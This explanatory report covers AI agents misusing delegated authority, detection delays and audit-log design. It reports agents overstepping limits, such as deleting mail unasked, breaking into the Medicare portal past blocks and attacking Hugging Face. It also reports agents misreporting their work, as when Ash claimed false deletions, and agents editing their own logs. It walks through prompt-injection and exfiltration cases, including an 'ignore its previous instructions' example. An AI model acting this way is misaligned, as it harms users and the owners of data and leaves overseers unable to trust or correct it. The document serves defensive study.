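# Audit logs that an AI agent cannot edit, and how they reveal misuse of delegated authority

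## How an AI agent comes to misuse authority it was given

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, send mail, edit files or run commands. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the permissions the principal lends it are its delegated authority. These terms come from law, where an agent acts for a principal and stays under the principal's control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same expectation to software. An audit log is an ordered record of actions that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the actor can check them later. Each event in the log is a log entry.

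Delegation to an agent usually involves more than two parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they use. Authority passes down this chain, and at every step it can end up serving a purpose the user never intended, either because an outsider tricks the agent or because the agent oversteps its task with no outsider involved.

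### The confused deputy

The trick is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It stored these in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

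The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed this, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

Nothing in this sequence malfunctioned. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for the user. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The term now covers any program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf.

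Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one a given request relied on. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not provide one for it.

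### Prompt injection

An outsider can misuse an agent's authority through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system beyond the document he sends in.

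In older software, attackers could similarly send commands to a database through a web form. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text in front of it, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. In the Tymshare case, the compiler's programmers knew which line wrote debugging output and that the user had chosen the file for it, and a capability could represent that choice. An agent's decision to send an email, by contrast, comes from the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's document together, and no line of code marks which of them led to it.

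The older term, "confused deputy", is used in slightly different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the user lacks the permission, as when an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets it. The wider sense also covers cases where a stranger plants text for the agent to read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes that situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

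### Ana's ticket

In an invented case, Ana works in customer support, and her company has given her an agent that can read and close tickets, look up customers and send mail. Someone outside the company files a ticket with an ordinary complaint. Below the complaint, they have planted a paragraph of instructions for the agent to collect customer records and mail them to an outside address. Eight events follow.

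1. Ana asks the agent to summarise the ticket and close it.
2. The company's identity service issues the agent a credential, a token that it presents to each tool as proof of its permissions.
3. The agent reads the ticket, planted text included.
4. The agent queries the customer database and receives 40 records.
5. A policy check examines the outgoing mail, finds that the agent may send mail, and passes it.
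6. The agent mails the 40 records to the outside address.
7. The agent closes the ticket.
8. The agent shows Ana its summary: "ticket summarised and closed".

The result is exfiltration, the movement of data to a person not entitled to it. After her own request, Ana sees only event 8. The message is incomplete but accurate, because the agent did summarise and close the ticket.

### Why access control does not notice

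Surapani and colleagues separate three ideas that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation decides whether policy, scope and delegation allow it. Access control expresses and enforces that decision. In Ana's case, authentication worked, since the agent presented a genuine credential. Access control also worked, since the support role includes customer look-ups and outgoing mail. But Ana had no wish to send these records to that address, and no component had a record of her wishes that it could compare with the mail.

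No single component is well placed to detect the gap, either. Ana made the request, the model chose the action, a runtime held the credential and a mail server carried out the call, and in many deployments these are four separate entities. The mail server received a well-formed request from a known sender. The agent needed permission to read the ticket system, which was also the source of the hostile instruction. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about email inboxes.

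Much security monitoring starts from refusals, such as a wrong password or a query that the database rejects, but here the system refused nothing. In Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a write-up of a practice support desk that security testers attack, the attacker uses the agent's privileges and every log entry carries the user's name. Someone who skimmed the company's log would see Ana's agent doing what looks like Ana's work. David C sees one chance for the defender to notice the attack, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right and the failed tool calls may stand out. That helps only if the attacker makes those tries on the company's own system.

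### Overstepping with no outsider involved

An agent can exceed its task even when nobody has planted malicious instructions. Zhang and colleagues open with the example of a user who asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. She asks only for advice, but the agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails on its own before returning its recommendations. The deleted messages are promotions, and she loses nothing important.

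One study measured how often agents take unauthorised actions, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. Each task was run with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The unauthorised action was always technically possible, and agents took it in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent finished its assigned task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the agent's environment led to unauthorised actions more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

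These rates don't represent everyday use, because every task was based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and the malicious texts were written in advance, with no attacker refining them against the target. The scoring also undercounts oversteps, because it looked only for the one that each task specified.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains why the software lets an agent do this. Access control enforces technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, but only process and convention enforce organisational delegation, which means that someone assigned the work. Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change by the hour, so an agent's permissions are nearly always broader than its task. The same is true of human staff. An engineer who can restart another team's service still causes an incident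 if he does it unasked.

In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents share a software-release system. Each is responsible for its own release but is technically able to cancel the other's jobs, and nobody tells either to interfere. When the prompt did not list interference among the available actions, none of three models tried it in any of 52 episodes per condition, although they had the tool to do it. When the prompt listed interference and stated its benefit, and the scoring rewarded agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes and DeepSeek V3.2 in 48. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes. The conditions are contrived, with one agent always starting behind, but the interference required no outsider or stolen credential. The agents used access they already had, so there was no denied request to record.

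After an injection, an investigator can find a foreign instruction in the material the agent read. In Ana's case, event 3 leads to it. After an overstep, there is no such instruction, so the investigator can only compare what the agent did with what the principal asked for.

### What narrower permissions prevent, and what they leave

*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the root cause of misuse to subtasks that receive more authority than they need and keep it too long, and considers prompt injection alone an incomplete explanation. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in joint guidance, reported by TechInformed, that an agent with excessive privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

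There is good evidence for limiting an agent's credentials to its task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) exposed five small language models to planted instructions in 128 scenarios, saved the request each model then made, and submitted it unchanged under different credentials. With a broad credential, the service carried out harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of the models' decisions, depending on the model, but with credentials limited to the task's actions and resources, it carried out none. The models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from what the service would execute. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit has to produce zero. The result also depended on a list of permitted actions that the researcher supplied for every scenario.

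The security company Quarkslab reached a similar conclusion with a demonstration medical assistant. The model was instructed to open only the logged-in patient's records. This instruction was enough to block a direct request for another patient's records, but not an attack through a comment hidden in a web page. A check inside the tool stopped the attack by comparing the requested record with the login session. In a simpler version, the tool took the patient's number from the session, so the model could not choose it. This is similar in principle to Hardy's capability.

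A credential that only allowed reading and closing one ticket would also have stopped events 4 and 6. But if Ana had asked the agent to answer the ticket, it would have needed to look up a customer and email someone outside the company. Quarkslab's check would not have worked in that case, because a patient is entitled to one record and a support employee to many. A limit of one customer per ticket would be well worth having, since it would cut the loss from 40 records to one, but that one record would still leave under a valid permission.

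An agent can also misuse its authority in other ways while staying within tight limits. Hagverdiyev identifies two: leaking data through the arguments of a permitted call, and repeating legitimate payments, which happened in a pilot run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, show that steps that each pass their own check can together violate the user's authorisation. In a second simulation by Kanchi, agents compete for attention in a queue of security incidents. Two different safeguards blocked every interference with another agent's incident, but an agent could still jump the queue by overstating the severity of its own.

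It is less clear how far a company can narrow permissions in practice. Kanchi holds that no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket and that tailoring limits to each task is out of reach at scale. The same simulations are more encouraging, since the safeguards cut avoidable missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 episodes to at most one. But in those simulations, a written record stated which agent owned what. Ana's assignment was a sentence typed into a chat window, so somebody would first have to turn it into such a record.

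### Why someone has to find out afterwards

Some misuse will therefore pass every check, so David C advises organisations both to constrain what the system can do and to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. How much harm follows depends on how soon somebody acts on that log. Until someone at Ana's company notices event 6, nobody will revoke the agent's credential or take the agent out of service, and it may respond the same way to the next ticket with the same planted text. The 40 customers cannot protect themselves either, because they do not know that a stranger has their records and the company cannot warn them until it finds out.

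Surapani and colleagues ask that people be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal and contest it afterwards. Ana cannot contest an email she doesn't know about. No refused request alerts her to it, and event 8 gives her no reason to look, so discovering it depends on a record of the earlier events kept by somebody other than the agent. Planted text that leads an agent to send an email might also lead it to delete a log entry, if its permissions allow that.

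## How long misuse goes unnoticed when the agent's output looks normal

The detection delay is the time from the first misuse to when someone responsible notices it. At Ana's company, it starts at event 4, when the agent queries the customer database for records nobody asked for. It ends when someone who can stop the agent learns of the misuse. Telling the 40 customers is a separate event that can come weeks after the company finds out.

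### Why the user is a poor detector

The agent's closing message gives Ana no hint of the leak, and checking the work she asked for would not help her much. If she opens the ticket, the summary will match the complaint. The outgoing email won't be in her sent messages unless the agent used her mailbox. To rule out a leak, she would have to check every tool the agent can reach after every task, which would take longer than closing the ticket herself.

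An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, memory files and tools. Each had its own virtual machine, with email, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run any command. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner who administered it, but most of the researchers approached the agents as outsiders without administrative rights.

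In the first case, a researcher named Natalie emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which had agreed to keep it secret, and later asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. Natalie kept pressing, and after she had twice approved a reset, Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had only cut Ash off from its mail. Ash's owner, Chris, discovered this when he opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The provider's copy did not depend on anything Ash reported.

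Other reports were wrong in less obvious ways. After a researcher complained about being named in a public post, Ash removed the name from its memory files and said the record was gone, although the name remained in the text of the running conversation. A second researcher caught the discrepancy by comparing Ash's claim with what it had written in a separate private chat. When an outsider asked an agent called Jarvis for all emails from a 12-hour window, it listed six. When he asked it to check again, it returned 18. Nothing in the first answer indicated that it was incomplete.

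A report of success can also omit a lasting side effect. An outsider asked Ash to monitor a file that changed each time Ash checked it. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" In a related trial, an outsider told two agents to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. More than a week passed before the owner intervened. The researchers set up the trial deliberately, so this isn't an ordinary detection delay, but the messages appeared in a chat service that people in the laboratory used daily.

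Some of the misuse involved no task from the owner, so there was no late or faulty result to make him suspicious. One researcher, who had no rights over Ash's mailbox, said he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another outsider persuaded Ash to keep a link to a shared "constitution" in its memory and then edited that document. The edits led Ash to remove members from the chat server and to try to get other agents to shut down. Someone who read only the conversation with Ash would not have seen the instructions change.

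The agents could edit the daily logs they kept. Ash deleted names from its logs at the request of the researcher who had complained. In another case, an outsider changed his display name to match the owner's, opened a new private channel and had the agent delete its memory files, including records of its dealings with people. An owner who relied on those files to find out what had happened would have lost the evidence.

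Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also describe five attempts that the agents mostly resisted. Agents refused to forge a sender's address, alter stored emails or pass planted instructions to other agents. In one case, the refusal rested on a poor check. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim after asking the supposedly stolen Discord account whether it was genuine. Ana would make the same mistake if she asked her agent whether it had mailed anyone else, because a false answer could look exactly like a truthful one.

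### Three incidents with dates

Few public accounts of misused agents give both a start date and a discovery date. The table compares three from 2026. Only the first involves a confused deputy. In the other two, included for comparison, agents went beyond their task without an outsider leading them to.

The dates for the first case come mainly from the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). For the second, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on correspondence tabled in Australia's parliament. The dates for the third come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage that month, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

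| Incident | Kind | First known misuse | Who noticed, when and from what | Detection delay | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant | Confused deputy | 17 April | Meta, 31 May; outside researchers were posting about the method that weekend | 44 days | Public statement 1 June; letter to a state authority 5 June; date listed for notifying users 19 June |
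| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Agent acting outside its scope | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August, from a review of past agent runs | At most 54 days | Email to the agency 10 September; public announcement 24 September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Agents acting outside their scope | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | At most 5 days | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July |

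### The Instagram takeovers

Meta built an AI assistant to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system failed to check that the address the user gave was the one on the account. An attacker could name someone else's account, give his own address, receive the link and set a new password.

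The attacker had no right to reset that password, but Meta's support system did, and it used that right for him. This makes the system a confused deputy, although Meta denies that the assistant was at fault. In its letter, Meta states that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, while This Week in Security describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot. The repair depends on which account is correct, but the system is a confused deputy either way, since Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had also worked as its programmers wrote it. Meta also holds that attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication, but security researchers cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) said that the method worked on protected accounts too.

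The user in the conversation was the attacker, so he would not report a problem. From the support system's side, each takeover would have looked like a successful recovery, in which a user asked for help, received a link and chose a new password. The rightful owner might later find that his password no longer worked, but he would have had little reason to connect this with a support assistant he had never used.

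Meta gives 31 May as the date of discovery but does not explain what led to it. Engadget reports that many security researchers flagged the method on X that weekend, and that screenshots and videos of takeovers were circulating on Telegram. Around the same time, an Obama White House account that had been inactive since 2017 posted an AI-generated political image. Publicity probably alerted Meta. If so, the attackers' carelessness ended the delay, and the misuse might have gone unnoticed for longer if they had shared the method with fewer people and left famous accounts alone.

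The start date is also uncertain. Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. Those discussions don't show that anyone was exploiting it then, but if someone was, the delay was at least two months rather than the 44 days in the table.

Meta disabled the assistant the day it learned of the misuse and cancelled the outstanding reset links. Even after it knew the method and had identified the accounts, it could not tell every theft from a genuine recovery. The filing in Maine puts the number of people affected at 20,225. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta called the count of 37 users there an upper bound, because the real owners may have accessed some of the accounts, and the same reservation presumably applies to the total. Meta also did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

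### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a public website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian health body. It then turned to the Medicare site between about four and five in the morning on 19 June.

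OpenAI later told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the portal does not hold individuals' private or financial data.

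The agent had been asked to find figures, and nobody had told it to break in. As in Ana's case, a reader of its answer would have had trouble telling whether a spending figure came from a published table or an internal file. This time, though, the website tried to block the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent met repeated blocks and got around them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Nobody acted on any alarm the blocks may have raised, perhaps partly because public websites turn away unwanted requests all the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

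OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company must have kept usable evidence of the June run. For up to 54 days, nobody had examined that evidence for this kind of behaviour, and even a complete record cannot shorten the detection delay until a person or a program reads it.

The 84-day delay often given in news reports is the time from the access, which took place on 18 June in American time zones, to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September, not the time the access went unnoticed. OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 of those days, and it told the Australian government that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports.

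OpenAI emailed its report to a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody there read it for almost 36 hours. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Staff began to validate the report on 14 September, and according to Tom's Hardware, the agency notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after the email. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

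The delay therefore depends on which organisation we consider. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice. Services Australia took 84 days, from 19 June until its staff read OpenAI's email, and might never have noticed if OpenAI had not written. The agency could have closed the hole in its server as soon as it knew, but it was OpenAI that could have stopped the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The attack happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills that was supposed to keep them isolated. A later report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’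 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

In this case the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days later, that the attackers had probably been its own agents. The delay was probably shorter partly because hundreds of agents working on one target are harder to miss than a single agent reading a few files before dawn. Ana's agent sent only one email, so her company should not expect to find it as quickly as Hugging Face found the attack, which took five days.

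### When the data never crosses the company's network

The user's employer may not hold the evidence. In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated an attack it called ShadowLeak on Deep Research, an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT that can search a user's mailbox and write a report on what it finds. The researchers sent an email containing instructions in text that a human reader would not see. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, it read the hidden instructions, gathered personal data from other messages and sent the data to a web address the researchers controlled.

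The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the data left from there. An employer could have inspected every connection made by the user's computer and the office network without seeing the transfer. OpenAI would have had traces of it, and perhaps so would the mail provider, whose systems delivered the messages the agent read.

ShadowLeak was a demonstration, so it offers no real delay in detection to measure. It showed that data can leave a company without passing through equipment the company watches, contrary to a common assumption. Ana's company is better off if it runs its own mail server, because event 6 then passes through a machine whose records it can read.

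### General figures for detection delay

Two large annual surveys measure how long ordinary security breaches go unnoticed. They cover intrusions of all kinds, so their results are useful for comparison but don't directly estimate how long agent misuse goes unnoticed.

The first comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches. It measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before someone detects him. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The affected organisation was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Mandiant (2026) links the longer median to intruders who stay in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often lack the usual monitoring.

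The median was much longer, at 122 days, for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The IT workers are the closest human parallel in these figures to a misused agent. Their employers issue them genuine credentials and expect to see them in the company's systems, so if their work is acceptable, little prompts an investigation. The parallel has limits, because these workers conceal who they are from the start, whereas Ana's agent did not try to hide anything. Even so, 122 days is probably a better starting point than 14 for thinking about misuse of permitted access.

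Mandiant also describes attackers who steal long-lasting access tokens from software suppliers and use them to enter the customers' systems. An intruder with a stolen credential also looks legitimate, but he usually uses it from an unfamiliar machine or in an unfamiliar pattern. Ana's agent used its own credential from its usual place during its usual work, so a defender has fewer unusual signs to notice.

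The second survey is IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches, based on research by the Ponemon Institute. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 in total. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* notes that the total rose by 2.5% after falling for five years. Only the 183 days measure detection delay. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. Slow detection may explain part of that gap, but large and complicated breaches are also likely to take longer to resolve and cost more.

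IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five organisations in its sample had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and that incidents involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. Neither figure can be used to work out how long an attack went undetected.

The two surveys' figures, 14 days and 183, differ partly because Mandiant counts the investigations it was hired for, while IBM interviews breached organisations. They also differ because the surveys use different kinds of average. If five breaches took 3, 5, 14, 60 and 833 days to detect, the median (the middle value) would be 14 days and the mean would be 183, so a single very long case can produce most of the difference. The median is the better guide to what usually happens, but the long cases matter more when a company is deciding how much harm to prepare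 for, because an agent may go on leaking until someone stops it.

### Cases that nobody has discovered

All these figures are biased because they include only breaches that someone detected. IBM (2026) describes its sample as data breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, and all of those organisations knew they had been breached. The sample therefore excludes organisations whose agents are still leaking data unnoticed.

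Suppose agents at ten companies begin to leak data on the same day. Five of the companies notice, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. On day 100 a researcher collects the known cases and calculates a mean delay of 30 days. That figure leaves out the other five leaks, which have already lasted 100 days each. If those five companies found their leaks that day, the mean for all ten would be 65 days, and it would be higher if they found them later.

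Let T be the detection delay and A the time between the first misuse and the survey. The survey includes a case only if T ≤ A. For any given A, it therefore estimates E[T | T ≤ A], the average delay among cases found by then, which is never larger than the true average E[T]. The error is worst when A is small, which is a particular problem for agents because many organisations have only recently begun to use them. A company that introduced its agent 90 days ago cannot yet report a delay of 122 days, however poor its monitoring is.

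Statisticians can account for cases that haven't ended yet, but only if they know how many there are. An engineer who tests 100 light bulbs can stop while 30 are still burning and include those 30 in her estimate of how long bulbs last. The same methods don't work for misuse that is still unnoticed, because nobody knows how many agents are currently leaking data.

Publication can also bias the sample in the opposite direction. Meta's dates are public because it filed breach notices with state authorities. A company that stops a bad email within a minute may have nothing to report, and the case won't appear in any table. The published cases may therefore be slower or more harmful than most cases that companies discover. We can't subtract one bias from the other because nobody knows the size of either.

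Estimates of how long misuse went unnoticed can also be too short, because an investigator can date the first misuse only from the evidence that survives. Kutscher reports that intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy is to delete logs after 90 days, which leaves victims unable to see how the intrusion began. If an investigator then treats the oldest surviving log entry as the start, the estimate leaves out the time before it.

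## What each log entry must contain

An intact log entry can still lack the details an investigator needs. Suppose the only record Ana's company has of event 6 gives the time, Ana's name, the name of the mail tool and the word "success". The investigator could see that an email was sent, but not who received it, what it contained or what led the agent to send it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for every action an agent takes. The recorder, the component that writes log entries, collects this information as the action happens. The table shows the eight fields for event 6, with invented details. Several rows contain a hash, a short value that is computed from data and changes if the data change.

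| Field | Question | Entry for event 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What did the model propose to do? | Send mail to r.cole@outside.example, subject "Customer list", with 40 customer records attached |
| Policy evaluation | Which checks examined the proposal, and with what result? | Outgoing-mail rule, version 12: the agent may send mail. Verdict: allow (event 5) |
| Human approval | Did a person authorise this action? | None required, none requested |
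| Execution | What command actually ran? | Mail tool, send, to r.cole@outside.example, same subject and attachment, at 10:42:07 |
| Effects | What changed as a result? | Mail server accepted one message for delivery, number 88213 |
| Context provenance | What had the agent read, and in which environment did it act? | Ticket 5127 (event 3) and its hash; result of the customer query, 40 records (event 4), and its hash; live system |
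| Code provenance | Which software ran? | Hashes of the agent program, the mail tool and every add-on loaded at the time |
| Delegation provenance | Who asked for the work, and what authority did they pass on? | Ana (event 1); read and close tickets, look up customers, send mail |

### What the fields add

The "intent" field holds the action the model proposed, not what Ana wanted, so its name is a little misleading. Intent and execution usually match, but software between the model and the tool can alter a call, for instance by copying a default address on an email. The "effects" field records the outcome as the tool returned it, without the agent's interpretation. When Ash told a researcher that it had deleted her secret, this field would have shown that the local mail setup was reset and that nothing was deleted at the provider.

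The policy field includes the version of the rule, since an investigator in October needs to know which rule applied in June. In event 6, it also shows that the check covered only whether the agent may send mail at all. The approval field should include the wording that the approver saw, because somebody who clicked "yes" to "reply to the customer" did not approve sending out 40 records.

The entry for event 6 reads "none required, none requested" because an empty approval field could mean either that nobody approved the action or that the recorder missed the approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem about whole phases of a task and suggests explicit markers as a possible remedy.

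Each refused attempt needs its own log entry. Nian and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log of completed actions would show only the approved email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had behaved well throughout or had worked around the check.

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the delegation provenance field for agents that hand work to other agents. The field identifies the agent that made the request, the matching entry in that agent's log and the authority it passed on. Event 6 involves only one agent, so the table applies the field to Ana.

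The eight fields describe the agent's actions, so none of them holds the words of Ana's request. An investigator needs those words to recognise an overstep. The company should therefore record the sentence she typed in a separate entry for event 1, and link to it from the entry for event 6.

### Whose name the log shows

The mail server keeps its own log and takes the identity it records from the credential the agent presents. That identity may be only the user's name, as in Bishop Fox's practice support desk.

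Companies can avoid this with OAuth, a widely used family of standards that let a program act with a user's permission without having the user's password. One of them, RFC 8693, sets out how a program exchanges one credential for another. Its authors, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Ana holds a credential that identifies only her, and any service that receives it is, as far as it can tell, dealing with Ana. Under delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential states that it is acting for her. The contents of such a credential might look like this:

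```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" line (for "subject") identifies the person whose authority the credential carries, and the "act" line (for "actor") identifies the program using it. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation credential.

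To get a credential that names both Ana and the agent, the agent's software sends the identity service a token for each. If it sends only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it sends both, the service may leave the agent out of the credential, so a company should inspect the credentials the service issues before relying on them.

If the support agent passed the mailing to a sub-agent, the new credential could name the sub-agent as the actor and list the support agent inside that entry as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The earlier names are only a history, useful mainly to someone reading the log.

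With impersonation, the mail server's log would suggest that Ana sent 40 customer records to a stranger, and her employer might well suspect her of theft. Delegation wouldn't stop the email either, but the log would show that the agent sent it while acting for her. Delegation also lets a company list everything the agent has done for any user, which it will want to do once it suspects that other tickets contain the same text.

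Neither kind of credential identifies the person who planted the instructions. He gave the agent text to read but no authority, so the only trace of him is under context provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' behaviour, distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. The ticket influenced event 6 but did not justify it. Context provenance alone cannot establish that influence, because it lists what the agent had read without showing which text prompted the mail.

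*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications, including the one that defines "act", give no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token or to mark the actor's type. So an investigator may have to know already that "support-agent" is a program and not a shared staff account.

### Linking entries across services

Event 6 leaves traces in the identity service, the agent's runtime, the mail server and the chat window where Ana typed her request. If Ana had three tasks open that morning, matching these traces by name and time would involve guesswork.

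*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party keep its own records and attach a common "audit context" to them. The context contains a trace ID, which identifies the whole task, and a parent ID, which points to the event that led to the current one. It also identifies the current actor, the person it acts for and the chain of delegation between them. Services pass the context to one another in the access token or in HTTP headers, the lines of metadata that accompany a web request.

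They suggest four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts, responses and approvals, so they would include Ana's request. Action records describe calls to tools and services at the point where they took effect. Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom. Authorisation transition records show each change in what the agent was allowed to do. An investigator could replay these transitions in sequence to work out the agent's permissions at 10:42:07, even if somebody changed them at 10:45.

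In Ana's case, the investigator might start with the mail server's entry for message 88213. The parent ID would lead back to the interaction record for event 1, Ana's request. The trace ID would bring up the database query and everything else the agent did for that request.

Shared identifiers matter even more when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Her own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the booking. Unless shared identifiers link the three agents' records, she can't tell which company to ask for a refund.

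The scheme depends on each party keeping honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. The method of transport also matters, because the identity service can sign a token to make later changes detectable, while an ordinary header is only as reliable as the program that sends it.

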